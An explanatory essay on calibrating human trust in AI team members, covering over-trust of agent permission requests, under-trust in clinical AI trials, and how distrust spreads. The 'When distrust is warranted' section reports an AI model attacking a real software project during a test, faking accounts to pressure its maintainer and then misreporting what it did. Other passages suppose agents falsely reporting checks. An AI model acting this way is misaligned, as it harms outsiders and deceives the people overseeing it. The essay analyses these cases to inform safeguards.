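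Planted errors are a better test of over-trust. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with an AI agent and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Complacency could explain the decline, but so could tiredness.

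Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. A developer whose own files are at risk would probably read more carefully, but this is unlikely to account for all of the 86 per cent who approved.

Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 202 developers, about half of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code. Of these, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. However, developers who inspected line-by-line records of changes were less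 likely to approve several risky kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files.

Some developers stop checking because the checks are tedious or uninformative, regardless of how much they trust the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking permission, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A command that looks like a routine installation can run any code hidden in the installation script, so a developer can read the command carefully and still not know what it will do.

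A quick approval may also be only the first stage of a check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) mentions four ways developers oversee agents: setting limits in advance, planning together, watching the agent work, and reviewing the results afterwards. Reviewing afterwards works well for changes the developer can undo, but it doesn't help once a database has been deleted or a patient has swallowed a drug.

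### When light checking is reasonable

Defenders of light checking can argue that nobody should verify everything when errors are rare and checks are expensive. Shaw and Nave themselves write that deferring to an AI is not inherently irrational, and may be the best policy if the AI performs better. The argument has a simple form. A check is worthwhile if

e × d × L > c

where e is the chance that the suggestion is wrong, d the chance that the check would reveal the error, L the harm the error would do, and c the cost of checking.

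Suppose a check takes three minutes and catches half of all errors. If the agent is wrong once in 100 suggestions, the nurse spends ten hours on checks for every error she catches. She could almost certainly prevent more harm by spending that time with her patients. If it is wrong once in ten, she spends one hour per error caught. The harm an error would cause matters as much as the error rate, so even with the more accurate agent she should probably check every insulin dose and accept most antacid suggestions unchecked.

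Participants consulted the AI less, or rejected more of its errors, when mistakes cost them money. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, users defer more readily to an AI's output when it is harder to verify. Deferring may be a sensible way for each person to save effort, but it means the errors most likely to get through are the ones that are hardest to find later.

The experiments may also make light checking look more foolish than it is. The AI was wrong on about 30 per cent of the later mammograms, about half of the puzzles, half of one group's medical cases and nearly all of the film questions. Participants who were used to more accurate assistants had little reason to expect this. If the AI had been right 99 times in 100, the same light checking would have let through far fewer errors.

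The defence is much weaker for the planted commands. They were rare, as the defence requires, but they were also easy to spot, took seconds to read and could have been very damaging on a real project. By the formula, reading each command was worth the effort, but most testers evidently did not.

It also assumes that the nurse knows e, which she learns mainly by checking. If she checks one suggestion in 20 because the agent has been reliable, she may not notice for weeks that an update has made it worse. She therefore has to check somewhat more often than the current error rate alone would justify, to find out when that rate changes.

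On a ward, the nurse also bears c, while L falls mainly on the patient. How lightly she can reasonably check depends partly on her colleagues. If a pharmacist independently verifies every dose, a quick look from her may be enough. But if the pharmacist only glances at doses that a nurse has already signed, and the nurse signs quickly because she expects the pharmacist to check, the dose reaches the patient without a proper check, even though both have signed it.

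## Under-trust: discarding an AI member's good work

A nurse who under-trusts the medication agent rejects suggestions she should have accepted, or accepts them only after redoing the work herself. Parasuraman and Riley called this failure "disuse" in 1997. It is harder to notice than over-trust, because when a nurse accepts a wrong dose, someone may trace the harm back to the agent. But if she ignores a correct warning about a drug interaction and the patient gets worse, the hospital will probably record an ordinary nursing error, and nobody may remember the agent's warning.

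### What the team loses

Excessive checking can reduce accuracy as well as waste time. Suppose the agent gets 95 doses in 100 right and the nurse gets 90 right by hand. If she recalculates every dose and uses her own answer whenever the two differ, 90 patients get the right dose instead of 95. At three minutes a dose, the recalculation also takes her five hours.

Doing the work twice brought no clear benefit in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). Seventy doctors worked on written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. One group diagnosed each case before seeing the AI's analysis, and the other saw the analysis first. The group that diagnosed first took 57 seconds longer per case and scored 82 per cent overall, compared with 85 per cent for the other group, but both differences could be due to chance. The time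 difference rose to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the procedure. The AI was usually right in these cases, though, and an independent first opinion should help most when the AI is wrong.

A team also loses when people never give the agent a task. A log of accepted and rejected suggestions does not record this loss, because the agent made no suggestion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer forecasting errors, although this may be because well-run firms are more likely to use algorithms.

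### Why people turn down good advice

Researchers have several explanations for why someone might reject good advice from a machine. Each predicts that a different change to an experiment will affect whether people take the advice.

| Possible cause | What a researcher can vary | What should happen if the cause is real |
|---|---|---|
| People judge a machine's errors more harshly | Whether a person or a machine makes the same mistake | Confidence falls further after the machine's mistake |
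| They are overconfident in their own judgement | Whether the alternative to the AI is their own answer or someone else's | They reject the AI more often in favour of their own answer |
| They cannot see why the AI is right | The evidence shown with its advice | They accept more correct advice when the evidence is good |
| They fear blame | Who has to answer for an error | They accept more advice when somebody else is responsible |

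Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested the first explanation. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical algorithm's future forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion".

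Some extra caution after a machine's error may be reasonable. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that a colleague's reputation, role and accountability help people make sense of his mistakes, and that AI systems have no equivalent. A nurse who sees a tired colleague misread a chart expects him to do better tomorrow. If the AI agent misreads one, she cannot easily tell whether the error was a single slip or will recur with every patient who has poor kidney function. That uncertainty would justify checking similar patients more carefully, but not preferring a forecaster with a worse record, as participants in the 2015 experiments did.

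### When people prefer the algorithm

Four years later, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite preference. Lay people followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, both when estimating quantities from a picture and when forecasting the popularity of songs.

The two sets of findings are compatible because the experiments differed in important ways. Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. The kind of task also matters. In earlier work cited by Logg and colleagues, people relied more on friends than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes, and people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's advice about an operation more often than a computer's. People may also defer to a machine that is widely known to be better than humans at the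 task. People generally trust new AI team members less than new human ones, but Schmutz and colleagues mention an exception in chess, where people trusted an AI's suggestions more than a person's.

For a hospital, the most important difference is probably what the algorithm's answer is compared with. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, people's preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. It also weakened among people who made forecasts for a living, and their reluctance made them less accurate. A nurse deciding about a dose is in both situations, since she is an expert and the alternative to the agent's answer is usually her own. Some apparent aversion to machines may therefore be a preference for one's own judgement. The 2016 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues fit this reading, because people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if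 they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

### Radiologists with an AI better than most of them

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) examines how experts weigh an AI's advice against their own judgement. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. For each possible finding, such as an abnormal opacity in the lungs, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would treat or follow up. The researchers compared these answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

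Some radiologists saw different patients in each condition. Others read the same 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier predictions. A third group read 50 patients' X-rays first without the AI and then with it. The researchers used repeated readings of the same X-ray to estimate how much the AI changed each radiologist's opinion.

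The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78 per cent of the radiologists did. It scored 0.85 on a standard measure of accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect classification scores 1. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's reading would have scored 0.88. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's, but it did not improve their accuracy on average, and readings took 4 per cent longer. Seeing the clinical history did make the radiologists more accurate.

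Agarwal and colleagues explain the missing gain with an equation for how radiologists update their opinion. In simplified form:

final log-odds = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × radiologist's own log-odds

If the two sources were independent, both weights should be 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a condition is present, and the AI's evidence favours it by nine to one. Giving full weight to both would raise the radiologist's estimate to 69 per cent, but the estimated weights raise it only to 34 per cent. Kong and colleagues reached a similar estimate for people working with chatbots.

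However, giving the AI too little weight could not have wiped out the benefit by itself, because in the researchers' model a radiologist who makes only that mistake still adjusts her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. The harm came from a second mistake, correlation neglect, or treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence even though she and the AI examined the same X-ray. For example, the AI might give a 30 per cent probability to a condition that one patient in ten has. This looks like a reason to raise her estimate, but she may already have allowed for the faint shadow that led to the AI's figure, and would then count it twice.

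Gains and losses therefore cancel out in the average. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had confidently ruled a condition out. About 48 per cent of radiologists did better with the AI.

Few radiologists in the experiment had a low opinion of the AI. In a survey at the end, only 16 per cent thought it inaccurate and 13 per cent thought it unlikely to help in practice. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain the under-trust. There is some evidence that overconfidence contributes. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI, whereas neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably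 predicted who would gain.

The researchers also considered a version of the blame explanation in which fear of liability makes radiologists willing to add a finding but reluctant to rule one out. They rejected it because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong. The cases were also historical, so nobody could sue over a missed diagnosis. Fear of blame is therefore a less likely explanation for the experiment's results, but it could still matter in a hospital. A direct test would have to vary who is held responsible for a mistake while keeping the AI's advice the same.

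Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. The AI would take the cases it is confident about. If missed diagnoses were harmful enough, radiologists would handle up to 51 per cent of lung opacity cases, mostly without the AI. The researchers doubt that this arrangement suits generative AI. Their AI was an image classifier from 2019 that gave probabilities without reasons, so a radiologist who disagreed with it had no argument to consider.

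### When the AI alone beat the assisted professional

More recent trials have used language models, which can explain their answers. Professionals generally do better with these models than without them, but often still do worse than the AI alone.

| Study | Professionals alone | Professionals with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues, AI's analysis first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
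| Everett and colleagues, doctor's diagnosis first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | about 87.5% |

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the remaining gap between the assisted doctors and the AI was small enough to be due to chance. An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) used the same cases and found a much larger gap. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for doctors without it, yet access to an ordinary version of GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' scores. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2025 trial in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

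Doubt about the AI may not explain the whole shortfall. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of cases when the doctor went first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI did. Doctors have less to learn from an AI that repeats their ideas, however much they trust it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, directly measured how often physicians rejected an AI's advice. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then with an answer from an AI that cited passages from guidelines and a textbook. When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched 64.3 per cent of the time and otherwise kept the wrong answer.

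The physicians rejected 61 corrections that would have made their answers right, and gave up 17 right answers after wrong advice. They therefore lost more than three times as many correct answers to under-reliance as to over-reliance. The AI's accuracy in the table also comes from these counts, which imply that the AI was right in 644 of 736 cases.

The results partly support the idea that people reject advice because they cannot see why it is right. Physicians accepted 76.9 per cent of useful corrections when they judged that at least one cited passage supported the AI's answer, but only 34 per cent when they thought none did. However, the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians who had already decided that the AI was wrong may have been less inclined to see support for its answer. Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews avoided this problem,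 and people again accepted more corrections when they could see which words had influenced the AI.

A later version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) added a trial from April 2026 in which 101 American physicians wrote management plans for cases that would normally go to a specialist, sometimes with GPT-5.4 and sometimes without any AI. Physicians scored higher with GPT-5.4, but still lower than leading models did alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the responses GPT-5.4 gave them.

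Many physicians in the trial made little use of the AI. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and some never consulted it. The benefit was concentrated among those who used AI, although they may have differed from the others in skill or in the cases they chose to ask about.

### Whether a rejection counts as under-trust

Rejecting an AI's suggestion is evidence of under-trust only if the AI is better than the person on that kind of case, which its overall record may not show. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an AI whose treatment advice was good in general but poor in complex cases, where a doctor could have been right to ignore it. But without AI advice, physicians in the study chose the best treatment for complex cases only 47.1 per cent of the time, so even poor advice might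 have been better than their own judgement.

Under-trust can be reasonable when the person could not have known that the AI was better. For example, a nurse may under-trust an agent because nobody has told her how good it is. The hospital should show her the agent's record before it tries to change her attitude.

The radiologists had this information, because they had read how the AI compared with other radiologists and had looked at 50 examples of its predictions. For most of them, giving so little weight to a confident prediction looks like under-trust. The label does not fit the roughly one in five who were more accurate than the AI, and it fits poorly where the AI was uncertain, because radiologists did better than the AI on those X-rays.

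The case is weaker for the physicians in dermatology. Chanda and colleagues never told them whether the AI's answers were correct, so they had to judge each answer by its citations. This was sensible, since the AI was right much more often when its citations supported its answer, but the physicians relied on the citations too much. In 75 disagreements, either the physician or the AI was right and the physician saw no supporting citation. The AI was right in 50 of these, but the physicians changed their answers in only 19. They had no way of knowing that the AI was still more likely to be right.

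The omissions in Wu and colleagues' trial are also hard to classify. Physicians may have left out some recommendations because they doubted them, and others because they thought them too obvious to write down. The automated grader often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Similarly, a ward nurse who already planned to watch a patient's blood pressure might accept the agent's advice to do so without recording it.

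### Why the cost grows as the AI improves

The same amount of doubt does more harm as the AI gets better. Suppose that the nurse, working alone, is right about 70 patients in 100 and that her errors are unrelated to the agent's. Suppose also that she accepts the agent's correction half the time when only the agent is right, and keeps her own answer 80 per cent of the time when only she is right.

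| Agent alone | Nurse with the agent | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right | 79.2 right | 0.8 |
| 90 right | 82.1 right | 7.9 |
| 98 right | 84.4 right | 13.6 |

As the agent's error rate falls from 20 to 2 per cent, she gets only about five more decisions right. Her scepticism does little harm with the weakest agent, because she alone is right on 14 patients. With the strongest, she alone is right on between one and two patients, while the agent alone is right on 29. In Kong and colleagues' simulation, better-calibrated trust likewise helped people working with the stronger of two chatbots but not those working with the weaker one.

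The shortfall would shrink if the nurse trusted the agent more as it improved. But she may not notice the improvement if she formed her opinion two versions ago and has ignored most of its suggestions since. A more capable agent may also be right for reasons she finds harder to follow. If it links a rash to a rare reaction between two drugs she has never seen together, she may mistake its correct answer for an error.

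The harm from under-trust also depends on how much work people could hand over. Declining one suggested dose wastes a few seconds of the agent's work, but a team that won't let an agent review forty medication plans overnight has to find many hours of staff time. Emanuel and colleagues expect AI alone to soon outperform both physicians and physicians using AI under their control at five basic cognitive tasks, according to a summary of their August 2026 *JAMA* article by epocrates, a medical reference service. If they are right, physicians' corrections to the AI's work on those tasks would on average make care worse. A hospital would then need to know which corrections still prevent serious harm.

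## Distrust of an AI member and how it spreads

A nurse who distrusts the medication agent expects it to harm her patients or work against her, even if she thinks it is very capable. Suppose she learns that the agent's developer has a contract with a drug company. She may still believe that the agent knows more pharmacology than anyone on the ward, and its expertise may worry her more, because it could favour the company's drugs in ways she would never notice.

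### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

*Trust and distrust* (Lewicki, McAllister and Bies, 1998) argues that people can trust and distrust the same party at the same time, because a relationship has many sides. It describes distrust as fear of another party, a readiness to see sinister intentions in its conduct, and a wish to protect oneself from the effects of that conduct. If trust and distrust vary separately, a nurse's attitude to the agent could take four forms, combining high or low trust with high or low distrust.

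| | Little distrust | Strong distrust |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | She accepts most of its doses and seldom worries about it | She accepts its doses but wants a pharmacist to choose the brand |
| Low trust | She thinks it means no harm but makes many mistakes | She refuses to work with it |

The rival view puts trust and distrust at opposite ends of one scale. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust*, place Mayer and colleagues' 1995 article in this tradition. Defenders of this view can reasonably reply to the drug company example that the nurse has high trust in the agent to calculate doses and low trust in it to choose between brands, which are two ratings on the same scale. Since trust always concerns a particular action, they can explain almost any example of mixed feelings as separate ratings for separate actions.

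It would be better evidence that trust and distrust are separate if they had different effects. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) explains that Luhmann thought they did. In his view, trust lets people take risks by putting bad outcomes out of mind, while distrust keeps those outcomes in view and prompts people to protect themselves. The paper also cites brain-imaging research that linked trust to regions involved in reward and prediction, and distrust to regions involved in intense emotion and fear of loss. These findings suggest that the two are separate but don't prove it, because opposite ends of a single scale can also activate different nerves, as heat and cold do.

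More direct evidence from questionnaires suggests that distrust is separate from trust. Jian and colleagues' scale treats the two as opposites because people who scored high on one tended to score low on the other. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people, who observed interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated both on the scale. A single attitude did not account for the answers, but treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes gave an acceptable fit. Spain and colleagues had earlier found the same split for ordinary automation.

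The split may instead come from the scale's wording. All its distrust items are worded negatively, and people may answer negative statements differently whatever the subject. A more convincing test would change one attitude without changing the other. Researchers could, for example, tell nurses about the drug company while keeping the agent's accuracy the same. If the nurses became more suspicious of a suggested dose but no less willing to act on it, a single scale for trust and distrust would be hard to defend.

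Some measures of distrust also include doubts about competence. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions, divides distrust into seven dimensions. Deception, dishonesty and malevolence involve an expectation of harm, but unreliability and incompetence are reasons for low trust. A single score across all seven would group users who are tired of wrong answers with users who think the chatbot is manipulating them.

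Researchers lose little by reporting separate scores for trust and distrust, since anyone can combine them later. But Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6 per cent of papers on human-AI interaction measured and reported distrust.

### An AI teammate that acts unethically

Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, tested how people respond when an AI teammate does something wrong on purpose rather than by mistake. Each team of two people and an AI carried out three missions in a simulated environment, and a confederate of the researchers secretly played the AI. In each mission, the AI acted ethically in some teams and unethically in others. After each mission, the researchers measured participants' trust in both teammates, including how much they monitored and feared them.

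The unethical acts affected nearly all of these measures. By the third mission, though, trust in the AI had returned to its level after the first. That level was probably already reduced, because the AI had committed one unethical act before anyone rated it. Still, it is surprising that trust rose while the unethical acts continued. Participants may have become used to them, or noticed that the acts did not harm them personally.

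The unethical AI had little effect on trust in the human teammate, although people reported less fear, paranoia and scepticism towards that person. Trust in either teammate was not significantly related to individual performance. Schelble and colleagues note that this differs from earlier research in which people lost trust in the AI because it was incompetent. The difference makes sense, because an unethical teammate, unlike an incompetent one, may do its share of the work well without directly damaging the work.

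In a companion experiment, *Towards Ethical AI*, Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 40 teams of two people and an AI complete three missions. Members of teams with an unethical AI trusted both the AI and the team less, and neither an apology nor a denial from the AI restored that trust. These teams scored no worse and finished faster, perhaps because the unethical option was also a shortcut.

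Forty teams is a small sample for ruling out an effect on performance. If half had the unethical AI, a simple comparison of the two halves would reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. A mission score could also miss the main harm from unethical conduct. For example, a hospital agent that quietly moved its own ward's patients up the queue for scans would improve that ward's figures but delay scans for patients elsewhere.

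Interviews suggest that people separate an AI's skill from its ethics. In the focus groups described in *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, participants had worked with a simulated AI that committed ethical violations. They trusted it less afterwards but thought they could still trust it to perform tasks. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies predicted this combination, though those who see trust and distrust as a single scale could again answer that the participants were judging two different things.

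Whether people lose trust in an AI after it acts unethically may depend on how responsible they think the AI is. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who saw themselves as something like parents to a developing machine. They said they would at first feel responsible for its unethical acts and might not trust it less, but the same acts would probably lower their trust once they thought it had matured. The pilots were predicting their own reactions, which people often get wrong.

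### What people do about a teammate they distrust

A nurse who distrusts an AI agent may want to withhold information from it. She may also guard against it by watching what it does, or work around it by phoning the pharmacist before the agent sees the prescription. If she only thought the agent was error-prone, she would have good reason to tell it everything she knows about a patient, because it would then make fewer errors.

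Much of the evidence for such behaviour comes from relations between people. Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017) list research that links distrust to revenge, organisational control and the cost of doing business. In Adler's *Swift Trust and Distrust in Strategic Partnering Relationships*, teams negotiated a hypothetical long-term contract. Trust made their dealings less formal, while distrust led them to compete.

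The best evidence on how people respond to a distrusted AI team member concerns guarding, such as monitoring the AI. In 2023, Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues measured several responses, including monitoring, and found that the AI's unethical acts affected nearly all of them. The claims that people withhold information from the AI or work around it are still largely predictions. The 2024 experiment measured trust, perceived ethics and team performance, which would not show whether anyone had withheld information.

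If people do withhold information from an agent they distrust, they could cause the errors that seem to justify their distrust. Suppose an agent gets 90 doses in 100 right when it has the patient's full history. A nurse suspects that it denies pain relief to patients with a record of addiction, so she leaves out such details, and it then gets only 70 right. She sees three times as many errors, some of them dangerous, and concludes that her suspicion was right. Anyone reviewing the ward's records would see an agent that performs badly, and would be unlikely to check whether information had been withheld from it.

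### How distrust passes between colleagues

Most people on a ward will hear about an AI agent before they have much experience with it. The National Academies committee expected reputation and gossip to matter more as AI systems gained autonomy, but its model of trust covered only two parties. Several studies have since examined what happens when a third party is added.

In *TIP* (2023), 15 pairs of people searched for threats with the help of two drones. After each of 15 sessions, they rated their trust in both drones from 0 to 1 and told each other their ratings. Each person then revised their rating of the drone the other had just worked with. The researchers could then see how trust changed after someone heard a teammate's opinion. Colleagues on a ward rarely share their opinions so regularly or as numbers.

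*You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports an online experiment with people who had work experience and an observational study in which participants had a financial incentive. In both, a human teammate's view of an AI strongly predicted the participant's own view of it. This link disappeared when participants thought the teammate less trustworthy. In the observational study, participants and teammates might have agreed simply because they had watched the same AI, but this explanation is less likely for the experiment.

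*Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from interviews with 36 people. Each had worked in a three-member team where a human or AI teammate spread trust or distrust of an AI member. Their accounts suggested that opinions spread more readily when they came from a teammate who seemed trustworthy. On a hospital ward, one complaint from a respected senior nurse might therefore spread more distrust of the agent than a dozen from a colleague known for complaining.

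A later experiment led by Duan compared how trust and distrust spread. Forty participants worked in pairs of linked teams, each with two people and an AI, on simulated reconnaissance flights with a remotely piloted aircraft. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within a team and from one team to the other. Within a team, people formed their opinion of the AI by working with it. Between teams, they were more vulnerable to distrust they had only heard about. They also favoured their own team when deciding whom to believe.

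Each pair of linked teams had four people, so 40 participants would make only ten pairs, and people who talk to each other are not independent cases. The result is preliminary and comes from a simulation in which nobody could be hurt.

There may be a good reason why distrust spreads more easily than trust. A dangerous suggestion is much stronger evidence about an agent than a harmless one. Suppose a sound agent makes a dangerous suggestion once in 1,000 cases and a bad agent once in 50. A new nurse thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the ward's agent is bad. If the first suggestion she sees is dangerous, she should raise that to about 17 per cent. She would then need to see about 156 harmless suggestions to return to 1 per cent.

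Gossip distorts this calculation because people repeat the alarming cases and leave out the rest. A colleague may have worked through 1,000 suggestions and mention only the one that was dangerous. Even a sound agent would make at least one dangerous suggestion in 1,000 about 63 per cent of the time, so the story should raise the nurse's estimate of the chance that the agent is bad only from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. If three colleagues tell her the same story and she treats it as three separate incidents, each on a first try, she will be 99 per cent sure that the agent is bad.

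Shared distrust is still useful when it starts from a good reason. If one nurse catches the agent reporting an allergy check that it never made, her colleagues should not each have to discover the problem through harm to a patient. But they need to know what she saw and how many suggestions she had looked at, because otherwise they can't tell her discovery from a rumour.

### When distrust is warranted

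In July 2026, an AI model gave a stranger good reason to distrust it while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. AISI had asked the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled.

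*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most severe case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by real people, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* reports that the model later claimed to have made an innocent mistake. The attack failed and caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs.

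The maintainer was in a similar position to a teammate, since he had to decide whether to accept the model's work. The fake accounts also exploited the way opinions spread between colleagues. If several apparently independent people say a contribution is fine, a maintainer has some reason to believe them. An AI agent that can pose as several people can fake that reassurance.

Confusion alone, which would mean the model lacked ability rather than good aims, does not explain its attacks well. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's simulated replications of the test, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. But its justifications were invalid, and it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety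 institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) adds that telling the model its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Whether the model was confused or hostile hardly matters to the maintainer, because the code would have done the same damage either way.

It is less clear how far this distrust should extend to other AI systems. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the test from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models. This difference is a reason to judge each model separately. However, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several developers, so a hospital could not be sure of avoiding them by changing supplier.

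The test is weak evidence of how often a medication agent would deceive a nurse, because Mythos 5 had a hacking task and fewer safeguards than models on general release. It is better evidence of which checks would help her. She would learn little by asking the agent whether its plan could hurt anyone, because Mythos 5 often answered that question correctly and attacked anyway. Recalculating doses would catch arithmetic errors but not a false report that the agent had checked the allergy record. To catch that, she needs evidence the agent cannot write or alter, such as the record system's log of who opened the file.

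Scharowski and colleagues point out that when an AI is untrustworthy, withholding trust may not be enough, and active distrust may be desirable. Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust can be reversed to show when such distrust is warranted. A nurse's distrust of her ward's AI agent is warranted if it would fade if the agent became trustworthy. If she distrusts the agent only because she read about Mythos 5, she would distrust a harmless agent just as much. She might happen to be right, but she would not know which of the agent's actions to guard against.

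## What an AI member does to trust and cooperation across the team

An AI agent can change how much the people on a team trust and help one another, even if they all think well of the agent. A nurse who used to phone the pharmacist about difficult doses may start asking the medication agent instead. She gets an answer sooner, but she and the pharmacist talk less, and each has fewer chances to learn how careful the other is.

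### Who trusts whom

In a team of a nurse, a pharmacist and an AI agent, each member can form a view of the other two, which makes six relations. The two people can also vary in how much they trust the team as a whole.

| Relation | What it might look like on the ward |
|---|---|
| Nurse to agent | She gives a dose it suggested without checking the chart |
| Pharmacist to agent | He approves a medication plan after reading only its summary |
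| Nurse to pharmacist | She signs quickly because she expects him to catch mistakes |
| Pharmacist to nurse | He relies on the weight and allergies she recorded |
| Agent to nurse | It calculates a dose from her figures without asking for a second reading |
| Agent to pharmacist | It treats his correction as final |
| Nurse or pharmacist to the team | Either goes home without worrying about the patient |

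A team of n members has n(n − 1) relations between members, so a ward with eight people and one agent has 72.

"Trust" may be the wrong word for how the agent relates to its teammates, because a person who trusts stands to lose something, and the agent loses nothing if a nurse misreads the scales. It can still estimate how reliable each colleague's information is, and people may notice when it acts on that estimate. If it asks one nurse to confirm her readings twice as often as anyone else, her colleagues may conclude that she is careless, even if the real reason is that she looks after the sickest patients, whose readings are often unusual.

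Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, treat team trust as a shared state that starts with members' trust in one another and then develops at the team level. Simply averaging members' trust in one another would ignore how work passes from one member to the next. Suppose the agent gets 10 of 100 medication plans wrong and the pharmacist catches nine of them. Only one wrong plan reaches a patient, so the nurse has good reason to trust the team more than she trusts the agent.

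Now suppose the pharmacist comes to trust the agent more and starts catching only five of the ten errors. Five wrong plans now reach patients instead of one, so the team deserves much less of the nurse's trust. She can't tell this from the agent's record alone, because the change is in how the pharmacist treats the agent.

### Trust and performance in human teams

The best baseline for human teams is *Trust and Team Performance* (De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie, 2016), a meta-analysis of 112 studies covering 7,763 teams. Trust within a team correlated with its performance at 0.30, almost the same as the figure Mathieu and colleagues give. The correlation remained after controlling for teams' past performance, so it probably doesn't arise only because successful teams become more trusting.

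The link was stronger in teams whose members depended more on one another's work. This makes sense, since a colleague's mistake does little harm to someone who never uses his results. Human-AI teams are interdependent by definition, so if the pattern carries over from human teams, trust should matter at least as much in them. Few experiments have tested this.

### Trust in low-performing drone teams

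*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) looked for a link between trust and performance in 22 teams. In each team, two participants, a navigator and a photographer, worked with a pilot to photograph targets from a simulated drone. They believed the pilot was an AI agent, but it was an experimenter writing in a restricted vocabulary. Each team flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes over two sessions, one or two weeks apart. Participants completed a 25-question trust survey after the fourth and tenth missions.

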